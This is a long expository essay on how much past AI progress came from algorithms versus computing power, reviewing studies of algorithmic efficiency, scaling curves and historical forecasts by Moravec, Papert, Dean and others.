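More experience does not help if it contains no reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Evolution strategies scored zero after a billion frames, and DQN and A3C scored about 50. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a few Atari games remained difficult after DQN, and that a 2020 system succeeded on 57 games using a meta-controller, which adapts the learning to each game.

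Many practical tasks also lack a fast, accurate simulator. Tesauro warned in 1995 that a program learning to trade might have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, and advised researchers to begin with problems they could simulate.

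## Statistical estimates of how much algorithms contributed

Several groups have compared many published networks to estimate how fast methods improve across a whole field. Nearly all of this work covers the years after 2012, when neural networks had already become the dominant approach, so it is only indirect evidence about why they stalled in the 1990s. It also helps explain why people who look at the same history give new ideas anything from a small share of the credit to most of it.

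These studies mostly measure compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old method's compute would have to rise to match a new method. If a new network reaches some accuracy with 10¹⁸ operations and an old one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10. This puts ideas and hardware in the same unit, since a tenfold gain has the same effect as ten times the compute. But the gain can vary with the accuracy chosen, and it is undefined if the old method levels off before matching the new one.

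### Image recognition after AlexNet

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 popular networks and worked out how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that this rate depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new methods seem less important, but they might never reach a hard one, which makes new methods seem enormously important. In one calculation, the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halved about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every three weeks.

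Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to the published results of more than 100 networks. It predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, its number of training images and its year of publication. If newer networks do better than older ones with the same compute and data, the formula credits the difference to algorithms. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They then used the Shapley value to divide up the gains in accuracy:

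| Change | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered most in the first years after AlexNet, when researchers all trained their networks on the same 1.2 million images. The estimate of data's share is the least certain, because Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks to calculate it without extra assumptions.

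### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They used about 231 language models with published scores on the Penn Treebank or on Wikipedia articles, and fitted the formula

loss = *A*/(*N*e^(*gY*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*hY*))^β.

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text and *Y* is the number of years since a starting date. The factors e^(*gY*) and e^(*hY*) make each weight and each word of text count for more as methods improve. If a network from 2020 with 10 million weights predicted as well as one from 2016 with 40 million, after training on the same amount of text, that would count as a fourfold gain from algorithms under the formula.

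Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so the rates of improvement in parameter and data efficiency combine into one rate for compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a reduction of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

People often quote the 22,000-fold figure without its qualifications. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation and say they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Their preferred estimate also has a very wide 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving, which over nine years means a gain of between about 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

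Even so, they concluded that compute had mattered more. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. By the Shapley value, larger networks and more training text accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. Algorithms accounted for about 41 per cent of the improvement from a basic recurrent network in 2012 to an LSTM in 2016, but only 7 per cent of the improvement from a Transformer in 2018 to GPT-3, which was much larger.

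The method has trouble separating the two causes because newer networks were usually also larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain about tenfold. Ho and colleagues also could not separate the effects of better algorithms and better training text, so their figure for algorithms includes both.

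### Looking for the gain in experiments

If language-model training really became 22,000 times as efficient, undoing the improvements in a modern network should remove most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
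|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before attention instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 |
| Newer activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the step size | under 1.05 |

The improvements achieved less together than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style Transformer by reversing the changes to normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare removing one improvement from a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how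 much better modern engines are. Ablations of AlexNet and other finished systems may exaggerate the value of individual components in the same way.

At this scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, counting both the change of architecture and the later improvements. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total gain was still only about 76-fold.

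### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation when they trained larger networks. For each design, they fitted a scaling curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = *AC*^(−α),

where *C* is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α, which sets how steeply the loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. When a Transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM therefore needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to keep up.

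The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 200 and 80, so even the better networks predicted poorly by modern standards. The 2017-style Transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one. The later refinements therefore seem to save about the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size, while the change from LSTM to Transformer saves more in larger ones.

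They identified one other gain that depends on scale, from a better rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger network. Under their rule, ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the developers of a model called Chinchilla found that weights and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The choice of rule matters little for small networks, but the 2020 rule wastes more and more compute as networks grow. It was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues derived it from small networks.

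Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated these gains over an LSTM:

| Source | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of weights and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

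The total depends on a very long extrapolation. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the largest took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 2023 figure is for a training run about 60,000 times as large. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

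The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its step size as carefully as the Transformer's, but they found little earlier work on how to enlarge LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Their LSTM also had only one layer, which worked better than two at the sizes they tested but might not at larger ones.

Their total is only 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure from Ho and colleagues. But it covers eleven years, from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues' figure covers nine. At one halving every eight months, eleven years would give about 90,000-fold, which is more than 25 times their total.

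The two groups disagree even more about the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. They assumed that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, so their formula could hardly show an advantage that grows with size. They also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, which fitted the data nearly as well. Published results alone were therefore not enough to determine whether the gains grew with compute.

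### Why the line between ideas and compute blurs

A scale-dependent gain needs both the idea and the compute, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted can illustrate this. Suppose that a laboratory replaces an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations by a 2017-style Transformer trained with 10²². The curves predict roughly these losses above the floor of 1.9:

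| | 10¹⁷ operations | 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.30 | 0.83 |
| Transformer's compute-equivalent gain | about 30 | about 1,300 |

The Transformer accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction in loss of about 2.1, whether it is introduced before or after the increase in scale. It lowers the loss by about 0.6 at the small scale and 0.5 at the large one.

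Measured in compute, the Transformer's share of the improvement depends heavily on the scale at which we measure its gain. An LSTM would need about 10²⁵ operations to match the final Transformer, 10⁸ times as many as the laboratory started with. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 18 per cent of that factor if we use its gain at the small scale and 38 per cent if we use its gain at the large scale. The difference in loss between the two designs is nearly the same at both scales, but the LSTM's curve is flatter at the large scale, so it needs far more compute to close the gap.

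The Transformer's gain rises about fortyfold from the small scale to the large scale without any new idea. Whether to credit that increase to the Transformer or to compute depends on whether one asks what the Transformer made possible or what would have happened if compute had stopped growing in 2017.

The choice of reference model has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. The laboratory's algorithms seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are twice as efficient as it every year.

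Comparing each model with the previous year's methods avoids most of this problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tries the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, and the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. The growth in compute inflates the first figure only a little because the models are only a year apart.

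### Recent estimates that disagree

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. That is about twice the rate they estimated in their earlier study of text prediction.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute most of the progress in language models to compute. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They modelled each score as a function of the model's training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789, and release in the last period instead of the first raised them by 0.692. Improvements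 in methods shared across the industry therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They estimated that training compute had grown about 5,000-fold between the two, and that this growth alone more than explained the rise in score from 30 to 85 per cent. They attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

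The periods are roughly a year and a half apart, so a shared gain of 7.5-fold is about 3.5-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore did not find slow algorithmic progress. They found progress faster than the 2024 estimate for text, alongside an enormous rise in compute:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks that match AlexNet | 1.7 |
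| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image networks of all accuracies | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, against an LSTM, with compute rising each year | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared methods only | 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests combined | 6 |

The 5,000-fold rise is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, and starting from GPT-4 would probably have made the growth in compute look far smaller. The compute figures for large proprietary models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates. To fit GPT-4.5's score, the formula also needs a large penalty, equivalent to losing all but about a fortieth of the added compute. GPT-4.5 may have been that inefficient, or the estimate of its compute may be much too high. Mertens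 and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates and still found compute dominant, but that version leaves out the large proprietary models.

Below the frontier, their results favour algorithms. Among major developers, the compute needed to score about 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of these small models may have learned from larger "teacher" models, whose training compute is not included in the figures.

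Jared Kaplan, who is known for the 2020 rule and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had also dominated the growth in frontier capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this count of operations includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining on text.

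Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 took 10²⁷·⁶ operations, 40 times as many. If both figures are right, Anthropic built more capable models about a year later with less than a fortieth of the compute. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is too high, the reduction in compute was smaller, but compute also contributed less to the earlier progress. Either way, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier than Mertens and colleagues concluded.

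Anthropic's experience may not be typical. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Final training runs use only part of a laboratory's compute, so the experiments that produced the better algorithms may have needed a lot of it.

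Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as an algorithm. Kaplan notes that the loss on text does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a finished language model to solve problems and write code. The studies of text prediction therefore do not measure any gain from that stage. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models also cost more to run.

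### Did the search for scale produce the pattern?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past algorithmic gains may have depended on scale because researchers were scaling up. When budgets grow several-fold a year, a laboratory has good reason to choose methods that will work well in its next, larger run and to ignore those that help only small networks. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might have looked for and found different improvements.

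The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit this reply, since developers of large models had adopted them. The small gains from these components on a small network do not show how much researchers could have improved small networks if they had tried. When researchers did compete on a small dataset, they made considerable progress. On the Penn Treebank, for example, the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned in 2017 had less than half the perplexity of Graves's 2013 LSTM, with the same amount of training text.

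Improvements on the Penn Treebank may not help elsewhere, because much of the progress there came from better ways to prevent overfitting, which matters less when text is plentiful. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM on web pages, its loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues had recommended and 5.9 without dropout.

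## Telling whether a stalled approach lacks computing power or an idea

The studies of algorithmic progress divide the credit between ideas and compute after a method has succeeded. A forecaster has a harder task, because the method has stalled and nobody yet knows what would revive it. A compute-limited approach would work at a larger scale, while an idea-limited one would fail at any affordable scale until someone thought of something new. The two look alike when stalled but lead to very different forecasts.

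### How long each shortage lasts

Suppose that a method needs *K* times as much computing power as its users can afford, and that what they can afford grows by a factor *g* each year. After *T* years they have *g*ᵀ times as much, so the wait is

*T* = log *K* / log *g*.

The plain digit network of 2010, for example, used a graphics card about 800 times as fast as a processor of the late 1990s. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that the computing power a euro could buy had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. An 800-fold increase takes 14.5 years at the slower rate and 9.7 years at the faster one. Counting from 1998, one would have expected the result between late 2007 and mid-2012.

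Nobody could have made this forecast in 1998, because nobody knew that an 800-fold increase in speed would be needed. The Swiss group learned how much computation was enough only by running the experiment. The required speed also depends on how long a laboratory will wait for each run. The best network trained for about five days, so a laboratory willing to wait two months would have needed only about 64 times the speed of its 1998 processor, and could have started after six to nine years. The growth rate was also uncertain. Ordinary processors became only about 20 times as fast over those 12 years, and at that pace an 800-fold increase would have taken 27 years. The wait was shorter because the group used a different kind of chip, whose development had been funded by video game sales.

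Even if the true requirement is ten times the estimate of *K*, the formula's date moves by only 3.3 to 5 years.

In the simplest model of a missing idea, researchers have a constant chance *p* of finding it each year. The expected wait is 1/*p*, and the chance of still waiting after *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the expected wait is 20 years, and the chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years is 36 per cent. Even then, the expected wait is another 20 years. If the method lacks computing power instead, each year of hardware progress shortens the remaining wait.

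If both are missing, whichever arrives later sets the date, and the expected wait is

*T* + (1 − *p*)ᵀ/*p*.

If *T* is 15 years and *p* is 5 per cent, this is about 24 years, longer than either wait alone. For the digit network, the hardware arrived last. Its activation function was published in 1998 and its method of warping the digits in 2003.

This model treats the two waits as independent, but researchers find ideas partly by running experiments, which take computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the only input that limits new algorithms. If *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute spent on experiments, their model is

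d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ,

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. This rate can be constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do algorithms.

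Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. Under OpenAI's spending projections, growth in compute slows from about 2028. In that case, agents would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, four years later than if the past trend continued. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption is open to dispute, and say they made it partly to keep the model simple.

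A constant *p* is doubtful as well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For a fixed number of researchers, *p* would therefore fall over time, but AI systems that help with research raise it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on a standard index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9 per cent more productive. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, that gain would need to be about 15 per cent. They call the calculation rough and say the effect has been growing.

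### Forecasts made before 2012

Researchers already disagreed in the early 1970s about whether AI lacked computing power or ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec, who was working on computer vision, found his machine far too slow for even that one function.

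Moravec tried to calculate *K*. In 1974 he estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second, a million times as many as AI laboratories had. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, concluded that this gap could be closed in ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030. *Power and Presence* (1998) estimated that the retina's edge and motion detection was equal to a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion for the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, published the same year, predicted that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s.

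The forecast date moved by more than 40 years, but his estimate of the brain's power rose only 100-fold. That accounts for ten years if transistor prices fall 100-fold per decade, as he had earlier estimated. Most of the rest came from assuming a smaller budget. The 1974 forecast assumed a national project costing a few billion dollars, and the later one assumed a personal computer costing $1,000. If "a few billion" means three billion, the budget shrank three-million-fold, which adds about 32 years. A hardware forecast therefore needs an assumption about budgets as much as an estimate of the computation required.

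Moravec's dates did not depend on any particular method, and he did not expect neural networks to be the one that succeeded. In 1998 he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots. His reasoning about hardware therefore gave no reason to invest in backpropagation.

Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do, citing fields such as chess, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied that many researchers avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson objected that Moravec's examples did not show that faster computers would help with those. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious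 and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge.

Hanson also asked whether AI would progress faster if funders dismissed most researchers and gave the others supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a workstation, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs a million times a workstation's power. In this model, they succeed in year 20. If funders dismiss all but ten and spend the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson pointed out that with no limit on the number of researchers, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Few people would accept that plan, which suggests that even those who stress computing power believe ideas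 take time to find.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert took the opposite view of neural networks. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights could not learn certain tasks. In 1988 they reissued it with a new chapter about the backpropagation revival. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) summarises the book's warning that the new networks had succeeded only on toy problems, that nobody had shown they would still work at a realistic size, and that networks "scale very badly".

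Papert also described a then-popular explanation for the earlier neglect of neural networks, which was that computers were too weak and researchers lacked ideas for training networks with several layers. People now give almost the same two reasons for the neglect of neural networks in the 1990s. Papert rejected the explanation because the influential new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Moravec's recollections support him on this point. The computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions a second in both 1970 and the mid-1980s, although their price had fallen from about a million dollars to tens of thousands.

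Papert was probably right that faster machines did not cause the revival of 1986. He attributed it to cultural fashion, but his own evidence supports backpropagation as the cause at least as well. The revival of 2012 did need faster machines, because nobody could have trained AlexNet on those of the 1990s. One useful way to tell whether a past revival needed more computing power is to check whether its decisive experiment could have run on the old machines.

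Papert's warning about scaling proved wrong for images, speech and text. But it fairly described the evidence in 1988, and supporters of neural networks admitted they did not know how the methods would perform on larger problems.

As an undergraduate in 1990, Jeffrey Dean, who later led Google's AI research, was convinced that neural networks only needed more computing power. He was right, but he badly underestimated how much they needed. He wrote his thesis on training one network with many processors, and hoped that 64 would be enough. Dean now says that networks needed about a million times the power of 1990 computers, and that computers became this powerful from about 2008. At the growth rates the Swiss group gives, computing power takes six to nine years to grow 64-fold and 20 to 30 years to grow a million-fold.

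Dean credits Moore's law, but even 1,000-fold growth per decade gives only a 250,000-fold increase in 18 years. His figure of a million must be loose, or include a move to graphics cards or many machines. In 1990, he had no measurement from which to predict whether neural networks would need 64 times more computing power or a million times more. A laboratory that had tried 64 processors and failed might reasonably have concluded that he was wrong about neural networks.

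### Whether the scaling curve is still falling

The most direct test is to run the method at several sizes and plot its error against compute. If the error above its floor falls as *C*^(−α), where *C* is compute, then halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. The formula for the wait turns this into a date:

| α | Compute needed to halve the error | Wait, at 100- to 1,000-fold growth per decade |
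|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 3 to 5 years |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 to 15 years |
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 20 to 30 years |

This test gives the forecaster an estimate of *K*, which Dean and his contemporaries lacked. It also shows when a method is improving too slowly. If α is 0.05, for example, a researcher who needs to halve the error should probably look for a new idea.

Curves can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the method's limits, such as too little data, too small a network or a badly chosen step size. Whitfill and colleagues plotted the length of tasks that models could complete against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. The points lay close to straight lines on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off at the top. One possible reason was that the developers had trained every size of Llama on the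 same text, which left the largest models with too little text for their size. Correcting for this imbalance raised the share of variation explained by a common slope from 91 to 95 per cent.

Error may also start to fall steeply only above some minimum dataset size, as it did for the image networks of Hestness and colleagues, so tests on only small datasets may miss the drop. A falling error curve doesn't rule out a better method, either. The LSTM's error, for example, was still falling when the Transformer overtook it.

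### Whether the method fails on toy problems

If a method fails on a problem so small that compute is practically unlimited, the failure suggests that the method itself is at fault. The clearest case is the one-layer perceptron, which cannot learn "exclusive or" (telling whether two inputs differ) however long it trains. Q-learning without safeguards can also make its errors grow, even when it has only one weight to learn.

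Slow learning on a toy problem is harder to interpret than complete failure. Papert describes a small network trained by backpropagation that learned "exclusive or" after 2,232 presentations of the four possible pairs of inputs. He asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. A similar network took 45,200 presentations, about 20 times as many, to learn whether the number of ones among four inputs is odd or even, a problem called parity. If the number kept growing by that factor for every two extra inputs, 20 inputs would take about 10¹⁵ presentations. Two experiments with different networks are a poor basis for such a projection, but it illustrates why Minsky and Papert were worried.

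The worry about parity did not apply to digits or photographs, because parity is an unusual task. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so very similar inputs have opposite labels. By contrast, a handwritten 7 almost always remains a 7 when one pixel changes. A toy problem is therefore useful evidence about a real one only if both are difficult for the same reasons.

Success on a toy problem can mislead. Minsky and Papert were right that a network that learns four patterns may be useless on a million. Improvements that grow with scale, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, are also hard to see on toy problems. Toy problems are better for finding faults in a method than for ranking methods that work.

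### New methods on old machines, and old methods on new ones

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested directly whether two decades of new ideas were worth more than two decades of faster hardware. Their field was satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver looks for a way to make each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. They ran three old programs and three new ones on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on a server bought in 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many it solved:

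| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new programs on the old computer solved slightly more problems than the old programs on the new computer. The two teams tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one program in a team solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

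Starting from the old average of 53 problems, new algorithms alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138. About half of the gain therefore required both. The Shapley value attributes 55 per cent of the gain to algorithms and 45 per cent to hardware, but this split does not show how much each depended on the other.

The results for individual programs are more useful for diagnosis than the averages. Twenty years of faster hardware helped Grasp solve only three more problems, so by this test it was limited by its ideas. Siege solved two and a half times as many problems on the newer hardware, so computing power had clearly limited it. A forecaster in 1999 who ranked the two on that year's machines would have preferred Grasp. Fichte and colleagues also ran a modern version of DPLL, an older search method that does not learn from its dead ends. It solved six problems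 on the old computer and four on the new one.

Fichte and colleagues warn that the results might not hold for other problems or solvers. They chose problems within reach of the old solvers and the old computer, and developers had widely used the same set to tune newer solvers. Every solver ran on a single processor core with at most 512 megabytes of memory, so the old solvers could not benefit from the parallel hardware that helped neural networks most. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the new solvers on the old one, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

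A time-leap experiment can explain the past, but a forecaster can run only the half that tests more computing power, because nobody can test an idea that no one has had yet. A large computer today has the power that a cheap one will have later, so renting 800 times the usual computing power simulates 10 to 15 years of hardware progress. This works only if the method can spread its work over many processors, which the plain digit network could not do.

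A failure in such a test is weaker evidence of a missing idea than it seems. Suppose a forecaster thinks a method is equally likely to lack compute or an idea. If it lacks compute, *K* could be anywhere from ten to 100 million, with each of the seven factors of ten in that range equally likely. A test with 1,000 times the compute covers only two of the seven, so a compute-limited method would still fail it five times out of seven. After a failure, the chance that the method is compute-limited falls only from 50 to 42 per cent. A success would show that the method lacked compute, so the experiment can still be worth running.

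### Whether the method suits the available hardware

The formula for the wait uses the growth in a particular method's running speed, which can differ greatly from the advertised speed of computers. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He arranged the work in about half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 million instructions a second, twice the speed of his desktop workstation, because the processors spent too long communicating. He recalls that other AI laboratories with these machines hardly used them.

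Neural networks suit parallel chips much better, partly because they mostly multiply tables of numbers. Dean points out that they also tolerate low precision. Many scientific programs need 32 or 64 bits for each number, but networks can usually train with 16 and run with eight or even four. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits, so designers can fit more circuits on a chip. Google's first chip for running trained networks was 10 to 100 times better in speed and in computation per watt than the processors and graphics cards of its time. For a method with these properties, *g* is larger than for computing in general.

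But a forecaster who ruled out every method that suits current hardware badly would make mistakes. Hardware can change quickly, as it did when graphics cards became easy to program in 2007. Researchers can also change the method, as they did when they rewrote recurrent networks to process a whole text in parallel. A method that needs this kind of change lacks an idea about computation rather than about learning.

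### Approaches that received resources and did not restart

People write histories of methods that came back, so the history of deep learning can make it seem that persisting with an old method usually works. Cyc is a well-known example of a method that didn't come back. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write down millions of facts and rules in a logical language. Dean says it was very labour-intensive and made little headway in enabling machines to learn on their own.

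Cyc had enough time and access to faster computers. Its main input was skilled human work, which does not become 100 times cheaper each decade, so no one could have used hardware trends to predict when it would succeed. Its supporters could always argue that it needed more facts, just as Dean had argued in 1990 that neural networks needed more processors. The difference is that processors were becoming cheaper, and networks improved measurably as they got more of them.

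Pretraining one layer at a time is a closer comparison, because it used the same kind of networks and hardware as the methods that succeeded. It did not lack computing power, since researchers had pretrained a network larger than AlexNet by 2009, but image researchers soon no longer needed the method. The broader aim of learning from unlabelled data succeeded later in language models, whose layers are all trained together to predict the next word. Whether the approach "restarted" depends on how broadly one defines it, and almost any failed approach can be counted as a delayed success if the definition is broad enough.

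Much more computing power was also not enough for kernel methods on photographs or for the SAT solver Grasp. These cases show that a forecaster should not assume by default that scale will rescue a method. They do not give a reliable success rate, because nobody has given a random sample of stalled methods 1,000 times the compute each.

The same bias affects which forecasters get attention. People remember Dean's thesis because neural networks succeeded and he became prominent. Other students in 1990 were presumably just as confident in methods that more computing power did not help.

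### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, applied this kind of diagnosis to the whole field in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the age of scaling, companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results with more compute and data, so they had little reason to look for another. He expected a further 100-fold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform AI, and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. The main problem he saw was that models generalise much worse than people do.

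He added that research does not need the largest computers, since AlexNet used two GPUs and the first Transformer experiments used no more than 64. This argument also suits his interests, because the company he runs, Safe Superintelligence, has much less computing power than its largest competitors.

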